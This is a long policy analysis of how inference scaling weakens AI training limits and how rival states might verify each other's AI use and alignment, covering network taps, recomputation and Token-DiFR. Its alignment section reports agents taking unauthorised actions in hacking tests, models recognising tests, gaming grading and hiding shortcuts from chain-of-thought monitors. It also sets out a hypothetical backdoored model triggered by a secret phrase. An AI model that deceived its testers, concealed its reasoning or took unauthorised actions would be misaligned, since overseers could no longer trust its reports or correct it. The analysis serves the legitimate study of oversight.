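A company can also spend its computing power on more copies instead of better answers. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and these are the active weights, or active parameters. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If a million copies each produce 50 tokens a second:

10^6 × 50 × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10^12 tokens a day

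4.3 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day

That is close to 10^24 FLOP, the size of training run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, and the company could use that much compute every day without training anything. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, it would need about 25,000 H100s. It would probably need more, since generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than training does.

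A training limit restricts how capable each copy of a model is, but not how many copies the owner of the chips can run. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. A million agents working around the clock could find security holes or write software on a scale no human organisation could match. A day of inference is still less dangerous than a training run of the same size, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

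If each task takes 100 times more inference, a company's chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to reduce the immediate impact of a powerful new model. This offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker may need only one good answer.

### AI research without a large training run

Agents that find better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which would weaken the training limit itself. So far, using more compute for inference seems to help with this kind of research only up to a point.

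METR (2026) asked how much a company could spend on AI agents before human researchers became the better investment. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR ran six long attempts and spent more than $10,000. The agents were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise.

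Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these attempts, though METR thinks its setup was inefficient. This matters because an agreement can more easily restrict agents that need many chips for experiments than agents whose work requires only reasoning.

In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents had to improve other models through post-training. On a set of school mathematics problems, they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped agents refine their initial strategy but not find a better one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on METR's results to conclude that the feedback loop from inference to better AI is currently weak.

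However, newer models are much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, with a separate coding agent running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Letting Opus 5.0 think for longer helped only slightly. Most of the progress seems to have come from new models rather than from more inference, which is somewhat good news for training limits. But a limit agreed now would come too late to prevent the training of Opus 5.5.

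Ord describes another way inference can produce better models. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Within three days, it was winning 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

A language model could generate its own training data very quickly. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a model with 10^11 weights could train on this many tokens:

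10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12

The million copies in the earlier example would write that much text in about nine hours. Most of it might not be worth training on, and judging an essay is much harder than judging who won a game of Go. In October 2025 Ord had seen no sign that any company had made the method work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla still considers the method a more serious threat to training limits than inference scaling in everyday use, because the cost of producing good synthetic data is falling fast. MIRI's draft offers some protection by allowing only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

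### Open-weight models outside any monitored site

A government can order a company to change how it runs a closed model, but the company can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly how long governments have to restrict a new ability before it can no longer be withdrawn.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference on Epoch AI's index of model ability was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, another 2026 analysis, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

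Running such a model takes few chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, perform about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. If a model with 10^11 active parameters fits in their memory:

6.4 × 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 32,000 tokens a second

That is enough to run 640 copies at 50 tokens a second. In practice the number would probably be lower, but even a few dozen copies hacking around the clock would be a serious threat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

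Ord expects inference scaling to make open-weight models somewhat less important overall. If good results require a lot of inference, a free copy of the weights is worth less, because the user still has to pay for the chips. He thinks open weights would still matter to people who need only a few very good results, such as someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon. The cost is also falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability drops five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

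### What the repairs would cost ordinary users

The simplest fix is to lower the training threshold. Ord suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP for most models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. Many current models have had such training, so the lower threshold might become the main one. If models could make good use of 100 times more inference, they would gain as much as they would from about 25 times more training, according to Ord's rule. MIRI's ceiling would then have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to compensate.

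Lowering the threshold of a reporting rule would make it cover universities and small companies, and might leave users with fewer and more expensive models. Users would keep today's models under a ban but lose most future improvements, even to small, cheap models.

Regulators could instead set thresholds on what models can do. European law already lets the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities, and under the accompanying code of practice, developers should take inference into account. But it is hard to decide how much inference to allow in the tests. AISI points out that longer tasks need more tokens, so a test with a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. To be safe, testers would have to spend as much as the most determined attacker might. They would also have to repeat the tests, because cheaper chips and better software make even an unchanged model cheaper to run.

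Users would wait longer for new models and probably pay for the testing. They could also lose useful abilities, since the skills that let a model break into a hospital's computers also help the hospital find its security weaknesses.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference as well as training in any measure of a model's performance. Ord objects that a threshold based on both would depend on how people use a model, whereas current thresholds identify dangerous models regardless of use.

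A cap on total compute would also restrict ordinary users more than hackers. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model with 10^11 active parameters could process 5 × 10^12 tokens. A chatbot with 100 million daily users, each using 5,000 tokens a day, would reach that limit in ten days. A hacker who used 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed in its tests, would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the cap.

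A cap on each user would be better targeted, but it would stop mathematicians and engineers from working on the problems where extra inference helps most. Attackers could evade the cap by dividing their work among many accounts. To enforce it, companies would have to track what individuals do with their models, and Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs.

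Limits on internal use would probably harm ordinary users the least at first. Under IFP's version of pacing, a company whose automated research became too risky would move computing power to other work, including serving customers. Users might get faster or cheaper service, though they would wait longer for better models. But customers could use the released model to do the same research, so a limit inside the company might move the work elsewhere rather than stop it.

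Existing law may not cover internal use. Ord notes that the European threshold leads to oversight only once a model is on the European market. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the law does cover internal use, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means for inference. Ord would at least require companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them. This would place almost no burden on users and make governments more likely to learn about a dangerous model before its release.

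### Once a dangerous model exists

People who want to halt AI development accept that a limit on training isn't always enough. Scher and colleagues write that governments must also control inference if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that could do much of the work of AI development. They write that this would require "more invasive measures", which is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early.

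Judging by the arithmetic for sixteen chips, the measures could be much more invasive than counting the chips in large data centres. If the dangerous model had open weights, inspectors would have to find clusters smaller than the ones the draft treaty ignores, and there could be a great many of them. If the model were closed, someone would have to monitor what its users were doing.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they listed inference scaling among the early signs that this could change. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies, and a model that anyone can download has produced working attacks on a popular browser. Neither event was a catastrophe, but both involved models that a ban on new training would leave in use.

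## Can one country check how another runs its models?

A limit on how countries run their models would mean little unless inspectors could check what happens inside working data centres. These centres hold customers' private messages and companies' valuable secrets, so the operator (the company or government that runs the chips) won't let foreign inspectors read everything. How much inspectors need to see depends on what the operator has promised. The table lists four possible promises, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

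| What the operator claims | What inspectors need | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| These chips run models and never train them | A physical measurement of the chips | Telling training apart from other work |
| The model running is the declared one | The model's weights and a sample of its inputs and outputs | The evidence is confidential |
| Total use stays below a cap | A complete count of the work done | A sample can't show that nothing is missing |
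| The model does no forbidden work | A judgement about what the work is for | No measurement settles it |

### Ruling out training

Inspectors can check the inference-only claim with the electrical measurements described earlier, without seeing any of the operator's data. Kimpson detected every hidden episode of training this way, but the test used a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than any model a treaty would cover.

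The claim also rules out rather little, since an operator could keep to it and still have agents do AI research or run a powerful model that no other government knew about. A government worried about either would want to know which model was running.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors who have a model, its settings and the input it received can run the model again and see whether they get the same output, a method called recomputation. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a version for two governments that don't trust each other's hardware.

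The evidence comes from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres touch, so some of the light passes from one into the other. The system also uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from pieces of data. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.

The check would go like this:

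1. Taps copy everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, including users' questions and the model's answers.
2. A simple device turns each batch of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The operator keeps the original data, along with a log of what each batch was and which model handled it.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed computer room on its own site.
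5. Computers in the room recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the data.
6. The same computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
7. Only the verdict leaves the room.

An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. If the data is genuine but the outputs don't match, the log may be false, or something may have malfunctioned.

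The inspectors need surprisingly few samples. Suppose the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records. The chance that 3,200 random challenges include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

This number doesn't depend on how much traffic the data centre handles. With a second round of the same size, the chance of missing the false records both times would be less than 0.2%. But 0.1% of a large operation can still be a lot of work. In the earlier example of a million copies of a model, that would be the output of a thousand copies.

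Both governments have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Cankaya doubts that two rival governments could ever agree to trust the same chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes that each government supply its own computer and a third party supply another. All three would receive the same data, and a verdict would be released only if they agreed. Ordinary AI chips could do the heavy calculation without access to the operator's reported answer, and a much simpler device would compare that answer with their result.

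Taps are a familiar technology. Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful surveillance. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya explains that engineers could add taps to any existing AI data centre. Unlike the stock exchange's devices, taps used under a treaty would have to satisfy two hostile governments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. As of June 2026, nobody had built and tested the full design.

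### Why honest runs can disagree

For a long time, recomputation was hard to use as a check because the same model can give different answers to the same question, even when nobody has changed anything.

Some of the difference between runs is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks one partly at random, so that the text is less repetitive. The rest comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

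In a data centre, the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. This causes tiny differences in the results, which occasionally change a token. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then change too. In one test, researchers gave the Chinese model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times, with the deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. An inspector who simply compared two texts would accuse many honest operators of cheating.

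*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) describes a way around this. Its main method, Token-DiFR, handles the deliberate randomness by having the operator and the inspector share a seed, a starting number from which a computer generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. With the same seed, both sides add the same "noise" to each token's score and select the token with the highest total.

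Suppose the model is choosing between "river" and "stream":

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| stream | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Both sides should get "stream". A rounding difference of 0.01 wouldn't change that, because the totals are 0.4 apart. It could matter only if two tokens were almost tied. The inspector therefore measures how far the reported token falls short:

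gap = highest total − total of the reported token

If the operator reported "stream", the gap is zero. If it reported "river", the gap is 0.4, which is too large to come from rounding. The inspector works out the gap for every token and compares the average with the average gap in honest runs.

The inspector's computer reads the operator's whole text and calculates, at each point, which token should come next given everything the operator had written so far. One harmless difference therefore doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because a model can process existing text three to five times as fast as it can write new text.

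With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers then tried to detect a model compressed to 4-bit precision, where each weight can take only 16 values. Companies compress models to save memory and money, and the compressed model behaves almost like the original. Token-DiFR detected the compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, or roughly two paragraphs.

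AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a test separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that the test rates a random batch of text from the compressed model as more suspicious than a random batch from the honest model. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues used a version that considers only settings at which the test flags at most 1% of honest batches, because false accusations would be damaging.

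Smaller changes took more text to detect. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, for example, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the method couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the three models tested, but it could when the inspector's chips and software matched the operator's. American inspectors checking a data centre full of Chinese chips might therefore need some Chinese chips of their own.

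A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares the numbers a model computes internally instead of its output tokens. It reduces them to a short fingerprint, and it detected the same 4-bit compression from two tokens. It doesn't need a shared seed, but the operator has to change its software to record the fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the model processed a text, but not that it generated the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

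These are strong results, but the models had between 8 and 30 billion weights, and frontier models are much larger. The experiments also didn't cover some common ways to speed up inference. Better software may solve part of the problem. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released code that makes one of its large models give exactly the same result each time, reportedly with little loss of speed. With such code, inspectors could look for an exact match instead of a close one.

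A mismatch still wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had made its models' answers worse for weeks before the company noticed. A country with a bug like that could fail an inspection without cheating. Cankaya expects the computers to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even if legitimate work rarely failed, there would be many false alarms. Checking larger batches of text would reduce the number, but the two governments would also have to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm.

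### Adding up total use

A cap on total use is hard to verify because the operator does the counting. Companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and random challenges can show that these records are accurate, but not that they are complete. Similarly, an auditor can check that a shop's receipts are genuine without knowing whether it issued one for every sale.

Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with an estimate of everything the chips could have done. If a data centre ran at full power all month and its records cover only half of that work, the operator needs to explain the other half. This method requires a good estimate, and the earlier power study found that electricity use alone gives a very loose one.

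Cankaya also suggests checking the chips' memory. A model takes up space, so inspectors could fill the free memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it back at short notice. If the operator returns them quickly enough, the memory has no room for anything else. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the slower drives would take hours. Amodo has tried a first version, but some capabilities the full method needs, such as telling one server's memory from another's over a network, have not been demonstrated.

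Even a perfect count covers only the data centres that inspectors know about. Checking a cap on a whole country's use would also require finding its undeclared chips, which poses all the difficulties of detecting secret training.

### Knowing what the work is for

According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work. Recomputing the output wouldn't reveal it, because the declared model did produce that output and every hash and token would match.

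The text often doesn't show what a piece of work is for. A video-game studio and a team building a better way to train AI might both ask a model to make a program run twice as fast, and the model would do much the same calculation for each. Under a pacing agreement that limited automated AI research, the studio's request would be fine, but the AI team's might be a violation.

Cankaya would have AI inspectors read samples of the work inside the sealed room and look for forbidden uses, such as fraud or help with weapons. They could also recheck old records as the software improved, which should discourage some cheating because an operator could never be sure that work that passed today would pass next year. But Cankaya acknowledges that purposes are hard to define in a form a program can apply.

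When violations are rare, an inspector can also raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 breaks the rules, and an AI inspector catches 99% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch about ten violations and flag about 10,000 innocent conversations. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and someone might have to read thousands of strangers' conversations to find the violations.

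Knowing who sent a request would help in interpreting it, because the same request means something different from a chip designer than from a school. The main AI companies already link requests to customer accounts. Relying on these records works less well when a government uses its own model, because the government would then be vouching for itself.

Governments could avoid some of these judgements by approving only models that can't do the forbidden work, so that checking which model is running would be enough. But a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also useful for AI research, and banning every such model would take away much of what people use AI for. Someone would also still have to decide whether an approved model was safe.

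### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, which may be the most valuable thing a company owns, so in Cankaya's design the weights and data never leave the operator's site, even in encrypted form. Every message from the sealed room goes to both governments, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Both governments would also approve the programs that run there. Otherwise, one of them could use the room to search for trade secrets or for the messages of people it disliked.

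Users might still object, because the operator has to keep their conversations for as long as inspectors may ask for them, perhaps for years. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets some customers arrange for it to keep nothing. A treaty could make that arrangement impossible. Keeping the conversations would also create a large store of private messages that a thief or the operator's own government might want. Baker and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to limit the intrusion, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

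Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic proofs mentioned earlier, may one day work better, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving the 300 tokens that Token-DiFR needs would take about nine days.

Secure enclaves are much faster. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't look into, and the chip can certify which program is running there. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how customers of a company with a secret model can use enclaves to repeat parts of the company's work, allowing for small rounding differences, without seeing the model.

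But an enclave's security depends on its manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the guarantee fails if the secrets stored in the chip leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys. Most AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, which China might not trust. Everyone also has to trust the software inside the enclave, since a badly designed program could send out the data it was supposed to protect. Frontier models also need many chips at once, and Ansari's companion survey of hardware, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that the secure mode on AI chips didn't yet support work spread across several of them.

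### Tools that companies already use

In September 2026, Ansari surveyed twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what models are doing, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict what models can do. The twenty include counting tokens, checking customers' accounts, filtering outputs and switching a model off.

Fifteen of the twenty methods have components that at least one major provider already uses commercially. Two more need perhaps two or three years of engineering, and another two, including zero-knowledge proofs, need five to ten years of research. The last, measuring the energy used by each request, is still only an idea.

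Ansari rated each of the twenty mechanisms against opponents in four roles, from the company that developed the model to the person typing the questions, at three levels of ability. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Most of the mechanisms let a company monitor its customers, and they depend on the company being honest. A state that runs its own models would control the token counts, the logs and the off-switch, so another country would gain little from being shown them.

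The ratings are mainly Ansari's own judgement. A second rater looked at seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. The second rater judged only how ready the mechanisms are, so this check doesn't support the more important finding about hostile states. The survey leaves out network taps combined with recomputation, which Cankaya designed with a hostile state in mind. Ansari's verdict is therefore a good reason not to rely on companies' existing tools, but it doesn't show that a purpose-built system would fail.

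### The first trials

Amodo is building a recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR, but it has not yet reported how well the whole system works. The closest result is Kimpson's test, which used an H200 that Amodo hosted but measured electric current and didn't recompute anything.

Lucid Computing is testing a different combination of tools at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the equipment goes on two servers with eight H100s each, which continue to do real work for the institute. It should let outsiders check where the chips are, whether they are doing the jobs the operator declared, and which model is loaded. Lucid hasn't reported results, but one of its targets is to estimate how much computing the chips do from their power use, with an error of no more than 10%.

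The institute will attack the system using a plan that Lucid can't review beforehand. This independence may be the trial's most useful feature. The project should take 18 months.

Lucid's first version doesn't keep the contents of the traffic. This protects users' privacy better than Cankaya's design, but nobody can check later what the model was doing. Lucid plans to add recomputation and have the institute attack that too. It also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find.

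Lucid cites an assessment by Amodo which found good progress on the algorithms for recomputation but little on turning them into a working system. Efforts to secure the computers that repeat the work, physically protect the site and ensure that taps are properly installed were all behind schedule. Nobody had started testing whether a recomputation system could withstand attack.

Companies have their own reasons to help. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same kind of check can help an operator protect its weights from theft and find bugs. An AI company might install part of the equipment for those reasons alone, long before any treaty required it. That would give engineers badly needed experience with larger systems. Lucid calls its design "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody knows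 how to get from sixteen chips to a hundred thousand.

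## Can one country verify that another's AI is aligned?

Even if Chinese inspectors could prove exactly which model an American company was running, they wouldn't know what the model would do in a situation nobody had tested. The company could in principle prove to them which data and code went into training and which tests it ran, because those steps left records. But the claim that a model is aligned is a prediction about how it will behave, and no accepted test establishes it.

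Much of this difficulty also exists within a single country, because companies can't establish that their own models are aligned. The best they could offer a foreign inspector is incomplete evidence.

### What a developer can prove

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes which claims about AI one party could check for another. The first five rows of the table are based on the brief, and the last is inferred from the fifth. If nobody can determine how a model works, inspectors have to judge it by its behaviour, which they can only observe in situations that have come up.

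| Claim | Could one country prove it to another? |
|---|---|
| How much compute a project used, and how much of it went to training | Now or soon |
| Where the chips are | Now or soon |
| Where the training data came from | Now or soon |
| That the developer followed its declared safety tests and safeguards | Now or soon |
| How the model works inside | Not with current methods |
| That the model will behave as intended where nobody has tested it | No accepted method |

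"Now or soon" may be optimistic for rivals. The brief suggests audits, hard-to-falsify records, devices in the hardware and whistleblower protections. But experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks could work between hostile states. The most optimistic estimate was that developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible.

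The fourth row is easy to misread. An inspector might confirm that a model passed its developer's tests for deception without learning whether the model is deceptive.

Claims about how a model was trained would be much more useful if researchers knew which kinds of training produce which behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. The researchers write that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. For now, even a complete and honest record of a training run wouldn't be enough to reliably predict how the model would behave.

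### Tests that the model may recognise

The most common evidence comes from putting a model in a situation and watching what it does. A bad result can be very informative, because people can see that something went wrong without needing a theory of alignment. Dong recounts that on 4 August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled hacking tests.

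Good test results are harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it really misbehaved one time in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be only about 5%:

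0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

Testers could then be fairly confident that it misbehaves less often than that, at least in situations like the ones they tested. But suppose the model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 tests reveal anything, and a model that misbehaved one time in ten could pass all of them almost as easily:

0.9^30 ≈ 4%

The testers' real assurance is now about a hundred times weaker, and they may not realise it, because they can't be sure which tests the model recognised. Even the stronger result might not be good enough, because if a million copies each did one task a day and failed one time in 1,000, there would be 1,000 failures a day.

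Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model. But Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions it gets, how many rounds of attacks it makes and which tools the model can use. Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources. A team of foreign inspectors would probably have less of both than the developer's own staff.

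The latest results are encouraging but ambiguous. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. These results could mean that developers are getting better at alignment or that models are getting better at detecting tests, and a rival government would have little reason to assume the first explanation.

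### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. If their methods worked well enough, inspectors could look inside a model for whatever would cause bad behaviour, rather than wait for a dangerous situation to see what the model would do.

Scher and colleagues say researchers can sometimes find and activate features inside a model that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, but that nobody can tell with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise considers current techniques inadequate for proving to another party how a frontier model works internally.

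It is also easier to find a harmful property in a model than to show that the model has none. A researcher who finds a pattern linked to deception could monitor it. But to declare the model honest, they would have to know that no other part of it could produce deception, which would require something close to a complete explanation of the model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read these steps. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much computation before it produces its next piece of text, so on a hard problem it writes down a partial result and uses that as input for the next step. Because the model needs these steps to solve the problem, they often contain real information about what it is doing.

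OpenAI has used chains of thought to catch misbehaviour during training. Investigators also used them to help work out what had happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to work this out.

A model's written reasoning is not a full record of how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests in which the written reasoning was not always faithful to the process the model used.

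Training can make a model's written reasoning much less useful. In October 2026 Google described a run in which it penalised a model for taking shortcuts to a high score and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

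If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An inspector who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

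This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the system that gave the penalties could not see the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. Google penalized the reasoning by mistake, but a government could do it deliberately to help its model pass an inspection.

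Claims about how a model was trained could help a great deal with verification. Inspectors might be able to check the training code and confirm that nothing in it rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. They can't prove that the reasoning is honest, but this check would give them better grounds for trusting it.

Even so, a model might be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. An inspector could approve a model based on its readable reasoning and learn months later that the model had been able to manipulate that reasoning.

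Developers may also stop relying on written notes. In September 2026, reports emerged that OpenAI's Astra used "recurrent depth", which saves computing power and lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about being able to monitor reasoning, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

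A foreign government would want more than Pachocki's word for that number. Inspectors could in principle check it, because depth depends on how a model is built. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to assess and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, and that the EU's code of practice turns this into a filing to the AI Office. No equivalent filing goes to Beijing, or from Chinese companies to Washington.

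### Inspecting a rival's model

The most informative inspections require the most access, and interpretability requires access to the model's weights. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would have public officials with security clearance run the tests for the gravest risks. This makes sense within one country, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to give such clearance to the other's officials.

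A government that handed over weights for inspection would also be giving its rival the model.

The tests can be as secret as the weights. A good test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon might reveal a lot about how to build one. A government with such a test wouldn't want to show it to the country whose model it was testing, or run it on that country's computers.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests confidential computing, which relies on secure enclaves like those described earlier. One side supplies the model and the other supplies the test questions. Both review the program that combines them, and neither learns anything except the final result. The scientists doubt that this could withstand every state-level attack, so they suggest doing the most sensitive work in neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

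Countries could still dispute the result of a perfectly sealed test. Suppose an American model failed a secret Chinese test. The Americans couldn't examine the questions to see if they were fair. The Chinese testers would see only the score, not the model's answers, so they couldn't easily tell whether the model was dangerous or the questions were badly worded. Releasing more detail would help settle the dispute, but it would also expose more of what each side wanted to hide.

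A state may also build its model to pass. When a company's model is misaligned, the company usually doesn't want it to be. A government could deliberately train a model to behave impeccably until it received a secret phrase. If the phrase consisted of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^20 possibilities. At a million attempts a second, trying them all would take:

10^20 ÷ 10^6 = 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years

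Inspectors would have to find evidence of the deception in the weights or training records, or hear about it from someone who had worked on it. The country could keep using the inspected model without exposing the deception, because the approved model would also be the dangerous one.

A more basic problem is that an aligned Chinese military system would do what the Chinese military wanted, which American officials might find more frightening than a system that sometimes disobeyed. The two governments do share an interest in ensuring that neither loses control of its AI. But inspectors cannot check that a system does what its makers intend without knowing what the makers intend, and for a military system that is likely to be secret.

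### Safety cases and joint testing

Since no single test is enough, a developer could combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. For a frontier model, the argument might go like this:

1. In tests designed to tempt it, the model did not try to disable its monitors.
2. It could not have planned to do so without writing the plan down.
3. Nothing in its training discouraged it from writing such plans down.
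4. Another system reads its reasoning and stops it if a plan appears.

Inspectors might be able to prove the third step from records and check that the monitor in the fourth is installed. The second step is much harder to verify because it depends on the model's reasoning. Dividing the argument into steps lets a rival's scientists challenge the weakest one instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

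It also shows how quickly doubt adds up. If each step had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be:

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

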